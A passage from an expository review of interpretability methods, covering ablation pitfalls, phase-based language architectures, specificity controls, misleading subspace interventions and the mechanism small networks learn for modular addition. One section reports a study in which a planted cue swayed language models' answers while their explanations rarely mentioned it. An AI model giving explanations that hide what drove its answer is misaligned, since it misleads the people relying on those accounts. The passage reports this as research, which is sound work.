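Neutralising a component can also understate its importance. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mention backup components in language models, which are normally inactive but take over when another component is disabled. Any flaw in the set-up also affects both tests, as happened in the FourierQK ablations when later characters leaked through the filter.

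### Phase angles that a network can do without

Nunley (2026), in *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization*, built a language model out of coupled oscillators, the Frustrated Synchronization Network (FSN). It represents each character as a list of 176 phases. In each layer, attention selects earlier characters, and each phase $\theta_t$ of the current character moves in response to the corresponding phases $\theta_u$ of those it selects:

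$$\sum_u A_{tu}\sum_{n=1}^{3}\rho_n\sin\big(n(\theta_u-\theta_t)+\varphi_n\big)$$

$A_{tu}$ is the attention weight, and $\rho_n$ and $\varphi_n$ are the learned strength and angle of the $n$th of three harmonics. With one harmonic and an angle of zero, this is the same Kuramoto pull towards agreement as in Ahmadi's vowel networks. With a non-zero angle, the current phase settles at a fixed offset from the others. Physicists call this frustration, so it is easy to give a trained FSN's angles a physical interpretation.

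The network also has a delay term, which pulls the current character towards the character that *followed* each selected character. If attention finds an earlier "th" that continued with "e", the delay term pulls towards "e". Nunley points out that this is mathematically the same as frustration, except that the angle comes from the text instead of a learned parameter.

Nunley retrained the network without the learned angles. The losses are in bits per character, so lower is better.

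| | With learned angles | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, after 2 epochs | 1.6892 | 1.6934 |
| Wikipedia text, after 30 epochs | 1.6050 ± 0.0038 | 1.6031 ± 0.0018 |
| Python code, after 30 epochs (one seed) | 1.2235 | 1.2217 |

The angles gave a small advantage early in training, but it had disappeared by the end. Nunley reports this plainly and presents the two versions as equally important models.

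This null result puts a fairly tight limit on how much the angles could help. With five seeds for one version and three for the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.003 in favour of the angles to 0.007 against them. The FSN beat a standard transformer by 0.021, so the angles could account for at most about a seventh of that lead. The early advantage of 0.004 is less certain, because it comes from three seeds and Nunley doesn't report how much it varied.

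It remains unclear whether the trained network uses its angles. The feed-forward block after each attention layer can also shift the phases, so a network without angles may produce the same offsets. Nunley reports that the imaginary parts of the coefficients stay near zero, which would mean that the offsets are close to either 0° or 180°, but the plotted coupling functions are averages over all 176 coordinates. The imaginary parts would also average zero if half the coordinates had an angle of 30° and half had −30°. Setting every angle to zero in the trained network would settle within minutes whether it uses them. The loss would hardly change if it doesn't and would rise sharply if it does, though even then a network trained without angles might still learn the task.

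Freezing the angles could show where the early advantage comes from. Nunley initialized them as random noise with a spread of 0.05 because the loss gives them almost no gradient at exactly zero. If angles frozen at those random values gave the same early speed, the advantage would come from the noise, not from learning the angles.

### Repulsion read from a minus sign

The average coefficient of the third harmonic was negative in the last two of the four layers, and the average coefficient of the second harmonic was negative in the last layer. A negative coefficient reverses a harmonic's pull, so Nunley interprets these signs as repulsion that moves a character's phases through intermediate states towards the right one.

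There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation:

- These coefficients all started at zero, so any drift at all would give their averages a sign. Three of the eight averages (two harmonics in four layers) ended up negative, which is no more than chance would produce.
- Nunley describes the negative averages as small, and the first harmonic is strongest in the last layer. With coefficients of 1, −0.05 and −0.05, for example, the total pull is still towards agreement at every distance.
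- A learned gate multiplies the result afterwards and can itself be negative. A negative gate turns repulsion back into attraction, so the sign of the coefficient doesn't determine which way a phase moves.

Nunley acknowledges that controlled removals of the higher harmonics and the signed gates "remain to be run". But an appendix describes the version without angles as having no harmonic kernel. If that is accurate, Nunley has already removed the higher harmonics along with the angles, and the network did just as well without either.

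The evidence for the delay term is better, though still incomplete. Removing it raised the loss by 0.076 after two epochs, about 18 times the increase from removing the angles at the same stage. However, this result comes from one seed, and the angles' early advantage didn't last. A comparison with Nunley's earlier model, which has neither the delay term nor the extra harmonics, suggests that a smaller effect would remain after longer training. After 50 epochs, that model reached a loss of 1.6272, compared with 1.5953 for the FSN, a gap of 0.032 that is less than half the early increase from removing the delay term alone.

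Given its role, the delay term should help in passages that repeat earlier text. The FSN's advantage over a fully trained transformer was 0.07 to 0.14 bits where at least the last four characters matched an earlier passage, and at most about 0.005 bits elsewhere. The earlier model did worse than the transformer everywhere, by as much as 0.42 bits on some long repeats. The version without angles kept the advantage on repeated text. This pattern fits the delay term's role well, but ruling out the harmonics as the cause would require a full-length run without the delay term.

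### A sine wave that never completes a cycle

A network may also not use a property that its architecture provides. For example, the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, may be a sine even though the network makes little use of the sine's periodicity. Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, a sine only rises, in an S shape much like that of tanh, a common activation function that isn't periodic. If a unit's inputs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 99.8% of them fall within this range, so the unit's periodicity hardly matters.

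Removing the unit can't test whether the network uses the sine's periodicity, because it removes the S shape as well. A better ablation replaces the sine with a curve that follows it as far as $\pm\pi/2$ and stays flat beyond. If the outputs barely change, the trained network wasn't using the periodicity. Checking that adding $2\pi$ to a unit's input leaves its output unchanged would be pointless, since the formula guarantees that.

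Inputs outside the training range give another test. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that networks with standard activation functions can't continue a simple periodic function beyond their training data. They proposed $x+\sin^2(x)$ instead of a plain sine, because training with a plain sine can get stuck in infinitely many local minima. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) reports that sine networks stayed almost perfect on sums far longer than those in training, while networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged) fell to chance. Longer sums can carry a unit's input through further cycles, so success on them is good evidence that the network uses the whole wave.

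### Is scrambling phase a fair comparison with scrambling magnitude?

The evidence that a network needs phase looks clearest in *Language as a Wave Phenomenon* (Yıldırım and Yücedağ, 2026), which presents PRISM, a model designed to isolate the role of phase. PRISM represents text with complex numbers, each of which has a magnitude and a phase. Each layer applies a Fourier transform along the text, multiplies the result by a learned complex filter and transforms it back. The task is to fill in missing tokens in 4,096-token passages from Wikipedia.

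Yıldırım and Yücedağ scrambled the phases in a trained network one layer at a time, which made the results 72 to 205 times worse. Scrambling the magnitudes made them only 1.1 times worse. They also altered the learned filters in two versions of the network, one with components that preserve phase and restrict magnitude, and one with components that can destroy phase. The table shows how many times worse each change made the results.

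| Change to the filters | Phase-preserving version | Unrestricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the phases | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| Keep only the magnitudes | 153 | 173 |
| Reverse the phases | 245 | 139 |
| Shuffle the phases | 160 | 161 |
| Remove the filter | 328 | 78 |

These trained networks clearly depend on phase, but 205 and 1.1 are so far apart partly because the two changes differ in size. Yıldırım and Yücedağ say that the filters retain over 95% of performance with phases alone. That figure seems high, because if the factors are ratios of perplexity, 1.41 would mean a rise from 6.06 to about 8.5.

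If the real and imaginary parts of the network's activity are normally distributed, giving every number a random phase makes the average cosine between old and new activity zero. Shuffling the magnitudes while keeping the phases leaves a cosine of $\pi/4$, or 0.79. In squared distance, the phase scramble moves the activity 4.7 times as far as the magnitude shuffle. If all the magnitudes were equal, shuffling them would change nothing.

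A fairer test would rotate each number by a random angle of up to 67° in either direction, which changes the activity by the same amount as shuffling the magnitudes. Phase might well still matter more than magnitude, but probably not by a factor of a hundred.

An ordinary network has a similar imbalance. Randomising the signs of its weights leaves a cosine similarity of zero with the originals, while shuffling their sizes leaves one of 0.64. Someone who ran both tests would probably conclude from this imbalance alone that the network stores its information in signs.

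The filter results also have a simpler explanation than a special role for phase in language. A filter that moves information five positions along the text has a magnitude of 1 at every frequency, so its phases alone determine what it does. Keeping only the phases leaves it intact, keeping only the magnitudes turns it into a filter that does nothing, and reversing the phases moves information in the opposite direction. Any network that combines information from different positions with fixed filters should therefore fail in much the same way when the phases of those filters are scrambled. Phase can also matter where no network or learning is involved. Yıldırım and Yücedağ cite Oppenheim and Lim, who showed in 1981 that combining the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another produces an image that looks mostly like the second.

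### Does PRISM's design force information into phase?

The phase-preserving version largely needs phase to do the task, because the normalisation limits what the magnitudes can carry. Yıldırım and Yücedağ anticipated the objection that such restrictions cause the dependence on phase, so they built an unrestricted version. It performed better (perplexity 5.80, against 6.06) and still depended heavily on phase, so the restrictions can't fully explain the dependence.

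However, both versions mark a token's position by rotating its complex numbers, and both combine positions through Fourier filters. The network therefore encodes position as phase before any training, and scrambling the phases destroys the position information. This makes it hard to accept the claim, in one of the paper's headings, that phase-based computation is "Emergent, Not Prescribed".

The effect is much smaller after retraining. A comparable network that used real numbers between layers had a perplexity of 6.15, which is 1.5% worse than the phase-preserving version and 6% worse than the unrestricted one. This network still filters in the frequency domain, so it may use phase within each layer. But it does nearly as well without carrying complex numbers from layer to layer, the part of the design that PRISM emphasises.

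Complex numbers helped more in a hybrid that combined PRISM with attention. Replacing the complex part with a slightly larger real-valued one raised perplexity by 12%, from 4.94 to 5.55. This is the paper's best evidence that the complex design is useful, though without a spread over seeds it is hard to know how reliable the difference is. Yıldırım and Yücedağ say they don't claim that language is literally a wave phenomenon or that magnitude is unused everywhere in the model.

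### Would a meaningless edit have the same effect?

Editing part of a network can change its output for reasons unrelated to what the researcher thinks that part represents. Researchers can check for this with a specificity control, which is a similar edit that lacks the supposed meaning. If the control has much the same effect, the original result is weak evidence for the researcher's interpretation.

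*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied such controls to language models that explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh tried three kinds of evidence to determine whether the models still used the cue internally while writing their explanations.

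| Evidence | Favourable result | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | On answers, the top components had 2.85 times the effect of random ones | On explanations the ratio was only 1.85, and the effect was 0.57 times its spread (both had to reach 2.0) |
| Copying activity from the answering stage changes the explanation | The model's next-word probabilities moved by 0.194 | Activity from a run with a *different* cue moved them by 0.189 |
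| A direction in the model's activity identifies the cue | It explained 91–97% of the variation on unseen questions | A direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61–76% of its effect on the explanation |

The last result comes from the model in which the cue direction had its largest effect. Removing that direction had 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue. This was significantly more than the effect of removing random directions that matched the general shape of the model's activity, and many researchers would have stopped there. Fitting a direction to scrambled labels is a stricter control because it repeats the whole procedure and removes only the connection to the cue. (Scrambling also changed which pairs of options appeared together, so the match isn't perfect.)

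Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each edit changed the model's activity, because directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. The scrambled direction's typical edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue direction's, so the comparison was fair. In a fourth model, the cue direction did pass one of the tests, but its edits were about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass and explains why it is hard to interpret.

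The models might have used the cue in a way that none of these edits affected, so a failed control doesn't rule out that they used it. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that such use is "not established".

In the invented network, a suitable specificity control would shuffle the eight phases among the eight heads. This keeps the mean and the spread the same and changes only the pairing of phases with frequencies. If each head needs a phase that matches its frequency, the predictions should get worse by an amount the researcher can calculate. If they don't, the network doesn't depend on that pairing.

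### Interventions that work by an unintended route

Even an intervention that changes the output exactly as predicted can be misleading. Makelov and colleagues give a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, $(x, y)$. The number $x$ tracks some property of the input, but the next layer's output depends only on $y$, which is zero for every real input.

Suppose a layer's activity $(x, y)$ is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. A researcher runs the network on B but replaces its activity along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with the activity from A. The activity becomes (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1, even though the network never used this layer to pass on the property. The edit turned a difference in $x$ into a change in $y$ that no real input produces, so the new output doesn't show that the diagonal represents the property.

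Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model working out which of two people a sentence refers to. A learned direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The same mathematics could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't appear to store it. They don't reject the method, though. In another part of the same model, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that did represent the order of the names, and confirmed this with further experiments on how the model used that direction.

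Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation that the edit activates a dormant pathway, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge an equivalent description, in which the layer contains two active pathways that normally cancel out. In the example, copying activity along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the output by +1, and copying along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes it by −1. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, but Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible because it would have to occur in a great many layers. On either view, the diagonal direction alone misrepresents what the layer does with real inputs.

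A simple check that doesn't depend on resolving this dispute is to copy the layer's *whole* state from A. This gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must be moving the output in the opposite direction.

When researchers train a direction to have a desired effect, it often moves the answer further than replacing the whole input does. In one small language model that judged film reviews, a trained direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect of replacing the whole input instead of rewarding ever larger effects,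 and most of the excess disappeared. So a larger effect is not, by itself, stronger evidence that a direction represents something.

The same can happen with learned phases if a researcher tries many edits and reports the most effective one. In the invented network, the researcher could also replace a head's entire output with its output on a second signal. If that barely changes the prediction but a hand-picked phase shift changes it a lot, the shift probably makes the head produce an output it never produces in normal use.

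## What does a well-supported mechanism in a small network look like?

The best-understood mechanism in a small trained network is probably the one for modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, between 0 and $p-1$, and has to output $(a+b) \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. Networks solve this task using waves whose phases are essential to the solution, but the average phase doesn't help explain how the solution works.

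### One wave per neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo $p=23$. Each neuron has an input weight $u_j$ for every number $j$ and an output weight $v_c$ for every possible answer $c$. It adds $u_a$ and $u_b$, applies an activation function to the sum and multiplies the result by $v_c$. The total over all neurons is the score for answer $c$, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

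FourierQK and OsciFormer have waves written into their code, but this network doesn't. Its weights could have taken any values. After training, each neuron's weights closely followed

$$u_j=\alpha\cos(wj+\varphi),\qquad v_c=\beta\cos(wc+\psi),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{23}$$

where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 11, the same for the neuron's input and output. Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 such waves, so it means nothing that waves can describe the weights. The finding is that one wave is enough, which reduces a neuron's 46 weights to five numbers.

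### Why the waves add numbers

The algebra is simplest if the activation function squares its input. (He and colleagues trained with ReLU, which turns out to make little difference.) Ignoring the amplitudes, a neuron's activity is

$$\big[\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)\big]^2=2\cos^2\!\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big[1+\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)\big]$$

Squaring has turned separate waves in $a$ and $b$ into a wave in their sum, and has doubled the phase. Multiplying by the output wave $\cos(wc+\psi)$ gives the neuron's contribution to the score for $c$:

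$$\cos^2\!\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big[\cos(w(a+b-c)+2\varphi-\psi)+2\cos(wc+\psi)+\cos(w(a+b+c)+2\varphi+\psi)\big]$$

If $\psi=2\varphi$, the phases in the first term cancel, leaving $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which peaks at the correct answer. The other two terms are unwanted and still depend on the phase, through $2\varphi$ and $4\varphi$. If several neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread, the unwanted terms cancel when the neurons are summed, while the first terms add up.

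For $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the correct answer is 1. Three neurons with $k=1$ and phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough for the cancellation. Their output phases are 0°, 120° and 240°.

| Score for answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi=0°$ | 1.26 | 0.79 | −0.28 | −1.14 | −1.14 | −0.28 | 0.79 |
| $\varphi=60°$ | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
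| $\varphi=120°$ | −0.53 | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.08 | −0.78 | −1.05 |
| Total | 0.73 | **1.17** | 0.73 | −0.26 | −1.05 | −1.05 | −0.26 |

Each of the three neurons always gives its highest score to a fixed answer (0, 5 and 2 respectively), and the inputs only change how large its scores are. Although no neuron scores 1 highest, the total is highest at 1.

Adding frequencies increases the correct answer's small lead over the neighbouring answers. With three neurons at each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer scores 3.75, answers 6 and 3 score 1.13, and all the others score −1.5. These two smaller peaks are at $2a$ and $2b$ (mod 7) and come from the factor $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$, which weakens a frequency for some pairs of inputs. He et al. prove that the smaller peaks remain even with all frequencies and perfectly spread phases, but are always lower than the peak at the correct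 answer.

### Why the average phase is useless here

The phases 0°, 60° and 120° have a circular mean of 60° and a resultant length $R$ of 0.67. Changing 60° to 240° reduces $R$ to zero but leaves every score the same, because it reverses the sign of that neuron's input weights and squaring removes the sign. Adding 50° to all the input phases and 100° to all the output phases also leaves the totals unchanged, so the mean phase could take any value without affecting the network's answers.

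The difference $2\varphi-\psi$ is much better to measure. If we number the inputs from 1 instead of 0, their sums start at 2, so each $\varphi$ falls by $w$ and each $\psi$ by $2w$, which leaves the difference unchanged. The difference also determines where a neuron group's output peaks. A group with $2\varphi-\psi=w$ would peak at $a+b+1$ and be wrong every time.

In the trained network, He and colleagues found that the points $(2\varphi,\psi)$ lay on the diagonal. Within a frequency, the averages of the sines and cosines of $\varphi$, $2\varphi$, $3\varphi$ and $4\varphi$ were all close to zero.

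The phases start out evenly spread because the initial weights are random, and the theory in the same paper implies that training preserves this spread. So training didn't have to create the spread, even though the network needs it. But the relation $\psi=2\varphi$ must have come from training. Two random angles agree to within 5° only once in 36 tries, so hundreds of neurons could not all satisfy the relation by chance.

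### Reverse engineering a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) began the work on this mechanism in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where they trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $p=113$. The model grokked, fitting the training pairs quickly but getting the others right only after around 10,000 epochs.

They first noticed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the numbers' embeddings, and that the rest of the network used only five of those. From this pattern, they proposed that the network multiplies waves in $a$ and $b$ to obtain waves in $a+b$, and scores each answer $c$ by a sum of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

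One frequency does not reliably separate the answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 of the correct answer's score. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies separates the two answers.

Nanda and colleagues then checked each stage of the proposed calculation. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, accounted for almost all of the matrix that converts the last hidden layer into scores. Waves in $a+b$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activity along those directions. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with one frequency explained at least 85% of the variance. Finally, they replaced or removed parts of the trained network.

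| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the scores with a sum of five cosines | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten wave directions | 5.27 |

The network is almost certain of the right answer in every row with a tiny loss, so the large percentage improvements in the third and fourth rows make little practical difference. The last row is more important because it shows that, without these directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which has a loss of 4.73. The proposed waves are therefore enough for the network to do the task, and it can't do the task without them.

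Four more seeds gave the same result with different frequencies.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Mean | Loss without them | Loss with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 15.3 | 6.5 | $5.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 45.7 | 11 | $6.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 44.3 | 6.7 | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 35.5 | 6.8 | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ |

The frequencies vary because neither the task nor the training setup favours any of them. When $p$ is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant (mod $p$) gives the same addition task with different labels, and the right constant turns any nonzero frequency into any other. Random starting weights and randomly chosen training pairs don't favour any labels either, so a network that settles on particular frequencies is an example of spontaneous symmetry breaking.

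Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could also follow it during training. They measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training data without them. The waves formed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. But these measures depend on knowing the final frequencies, a limitation *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out for progress measures generally, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

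### Which frequency takes over?

He and colleagues also explain how a neuron gets its single frequency. Its random starting weights contain all the frequencies at once, each with its own amplitudes and phases. While the weights are small, the frequencies barely affect one another. With squared activations and training on every pair, each one follows

$$\dot\alpha\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D\approx -p\left(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

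where $D=2\varphi-\psi$. Starting from equal amplitudes, the bracket stays positive, so $D$ shrinks towards zero. The amplitudes grow fastest when $D$ is small, and their own growth speeds them up further. If two frequencies start with equal amplitudes, and $D$ is 10° for one and 60° for the other, the first initially grows about twice as fast. It soon dominates the neuron.

Alignment happens early. For a wave with equal starting amplitudes, the equations imply that $\sin D$ falls to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time $\beta$ has doubled, so a mismatch that starts at 90° shrinks to about 4°.

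The starting values therefore determine which frequency a neuron ends up with, as they largely did in FourierQK. But here the theory explains this dependence. The claim about the mechanism doesn't require any particular frequency, and almost every starting point leads to $\psi=2\varphi$.

The theory describes only the early stage of training, with small starting weights and squared activations. He and colleagues found that squaring often makes training unstable, because a few neurons grow much faster than the rest. For ReLU, they show that a neuron's main frequency still reinforces itself but leaks slightly into its multiples. The theory allows only odd multiples in the output weights, but the experiment also showed the second multiple.

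### Two predictions that could have failed

The derivation leads to a surprising prediction that ReLU in a trained network can be replaced by an even power but not by an odd one. An even power of the summed inputs contains a wave with phase $2\varphi$, which the output phase can cancel. An odd power contains only odd multiples of $\varphi$, so the useful terms cancel when we add up neurons with evenly spread phases. ReLU is half $x$ plus half $|x|$, and only the $|x|$ part should matter.

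He and colleagues made these replacements without retraining. The network kept 100% accuracy with $|x|$, $x^2$, $x^4$ and $x^8$, but scored 4.1% with $x$ and 3.6% with $x^3$, about the same as guessing among 23 answers. They present this as a surprising observation with an explanation, not as an advance prediction. It is still a demanding test, because few other explanations would lead anyone to expect that $x^8$ works and $x^3$ doesn't.

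They also tested the spread of phases, using 128 neurons with weights set by formula instead of training. The middle column below, calculated from the derivation, gives the fraction of the term $2\cos(wc+2\varphi)$ that remains after averaging over the range.

| Range of phases | Unwanted term remaining | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0–72° | 76% | 4.82 |
| 0–144° | 23% | 0.002 |
| 0–216° | 16% | $1.2\times10^{-9}$ |
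| 0–288° | 19% | $3.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0–360° | 0% | $7.4\times10^{-15}$ |

The loss doesn't fall steadily as the range widens, and is higher for 288° than for 216°. Someone who believed only that more variety is better would take this for noise. The derivation puts all five results in the right order. It also implies that phases between 0° and 180° would cancel perfectly, even though their mean is 90° and their $R$ is 0.64.

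With the same 128 neurons and evenly spread phases, the average loss also fell as the number of frequencies increased, from 1.64 for one frequency to 0.03 for four and practically zero for all eleven.

Even in this simple task, the training data can reveal the answers to held-out examples. He and colleagues trained most of their networks on every pair, but for an experiment on grokking they held out a quarter. Accuracy on the held-out pairs soon rose to about 70%, long before the network had learned to add. The network treats $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ as the same input, and about 72% of the held-out pairs also appeared in the training data in reverse order. He and colleagues noticed this and showed that the network got all the other held-out pairs wrong at that stage. Putting both orderings of a pair in the same set would avoid this problem.

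### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers disagree about whether all networks add in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two algorithms that both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock", which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues' network, adds the two angles. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. When the points are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre, so its direction is hard to read.

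The two algorithms predict different scores:

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention weights, for $p=59$. When they kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula only 75%. With three circles, the constant-attention network had 91.4% accuracy and the ordinary one had 100%. As they gradually turned attention on, the networks changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched.

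The pizza factor also appears, squared, in the derivation above, so the networks that He and colleagues studied are closer to pizzas than to clocks. Zhong and colleagues had not worked out how the hidden layer converts a midpoint into a wave in $a+b$. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they had checked this step only by running every possible input.

They also found that the networks varied much more than "the network learns a circle" suggests. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion for circularity is strict because it requires each of the embedding's four main directions to be almost purely one wave. If two frequencies are equally strong, those directions can mix them, so some of the remaining networks may still use a handful of waves. Zhong and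 colleagues did not explain how most of the remaining networks work.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which two remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together identify it.

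They model a neuron as a pair of input waves and an output wave whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. When the input phases are equal, this gives $\psi=2\varphi$ again. They could replace neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in $a+b$.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, group all the neurons that belong to one frequency and compare the shapes formed by their joint activity across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that constant and learned attention do not lead to different circuits after all.

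How far this settles the dispute depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Both kinds of network combine a few frequencies to isolate the answer, so a shared template is plausible. But the template is too loose to predict which pairs of inputs are hardest for a network, while the pizza formula does predict this. Predicting a particular network's errors therefore still requires knowing which kind it is.

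### From adding numbers to shuffling cards

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can follow one another and can all be undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another. Doing two shuffles in a row always gives the same result as a single shuffle, but unlike in addition, the order matters.

Researchers have also disagreed about what networks learn here. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which for modular addition reduces to adding angles. Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions and instead found circuits based on cosets. One coset is the set of all shuffles that move the top card to third place.

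He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, give a theorem for any finite group. They study a network with squared activations and separate input weights for the first and second operation, trained on every possible pair (14,400 for the shuffles of five cards). An irreducible representation takes the place of a frequency. It is a way of writing the group's elements as matrices that can't be split into smaller independent blocks. The shuffles of five cards have seven irreducible representations, the largest of which uses six-by-six matrices.

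According to the theorem, with probability one, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, where that is different). The neuron's weights within that representation also become as simple as possible. For example, a six-by-six table of coefficients reduces to the product of one row and one column, which takes 11 free numbers instead of 36. The output coefficients are proportional to the product of the two sets of input coefficients, so in modular addition the output phase is the sum of the input phases. The even spread of phases and frequencies has been proved only for commutative groups.

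This doesn't rule out cosets, because both descriptions can fit the same neuron. If a neuron's response depends only on where the top card goes, the response is constant on each coset of the kind just described, and it also lies within a single irreducible representation once we subtract its average. This example doesn't show whether trained networks generally contain such neurons, and McCracken and colleagues' proposal that some form of coset explains every group remains a conjecture.

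### What varies and what doesn't

| Property | New seed | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Which frequencies | Varies | Varies |
| How many frequencies | Varies slightly | From a handful to all of them |
| A neuron's phase | Varies | Varies |
| Output phase equals the sum of the input phases | Stays | Stays, in the networks where researchers examined it |
| Weaker scores for some differences $a-b$ | Stays | Strong with constant attention, weak with ordinary attention |

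The number of frequencies a network learns depends on small changes to its architecture. According to McCracken and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every available frequency, but adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a few. In the networks with these additions, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The modulus can also favour certain frequencies. Because 66 isn't prime, multiplying by a constant modulo 66 can't turn every frequency into every other, which breaks the symmetry between them. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with this modulus learned frequencies that share a factor with 66 more often, in every architecture they tried.

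*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that circles are common across studies. They are hard to dismiss as a side effect of training any classifier, because a general theory called neural collapse predicts a different arrangement. According to that theory, a network with $p$ possible answers will arrange them symmetrically in $p-1$ dimensions, whereas a circle takes only two and keeps neighbouring numbers next to each other.

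### How much did the tidy task help?

The small network and simple task made the mechanism much easier for Nanda and colleagues to find. They already knew that addition on a circle is a rotation, so they had reason to look for waves. Each weight into or out of the network belongs to a known number, so plotting the weights in order is enough to reveal a wave. The network also has only one task, so nothing else interferes with an ablation. Even under these conditions, they needed a great deal of manual work, and they warn that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

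Training conditions also made the networks easier to interpret. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the waves only with weight decay or some other regularisation, and the waves were much less distinct in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. To make the phases easier to interpret, He and colleagues used far more neurons than the task requires. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrower networks more often contain a second frequency.

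But a simple task doesn't produce strong evidence by itself. OsciFormer's demonstrations were just as small but much less conclusive. The evidence for modular addition is stronger because the proposed formula predicts what each part contributes, so researchers could test it by removing the waves, keeping only the waves or swapping the activation function. Several groups have run such tests on different architectures, and they now disagree mostly about how to describe the variants.

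Some basic questions are still open. McCracken and colleagues can make a network switch from using every frequency to using a few, but they don't know why the switch happens, and nobody has yet worked out how many neurons each frequency needs.

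## Does the pattern survive a change of set-up or scale?

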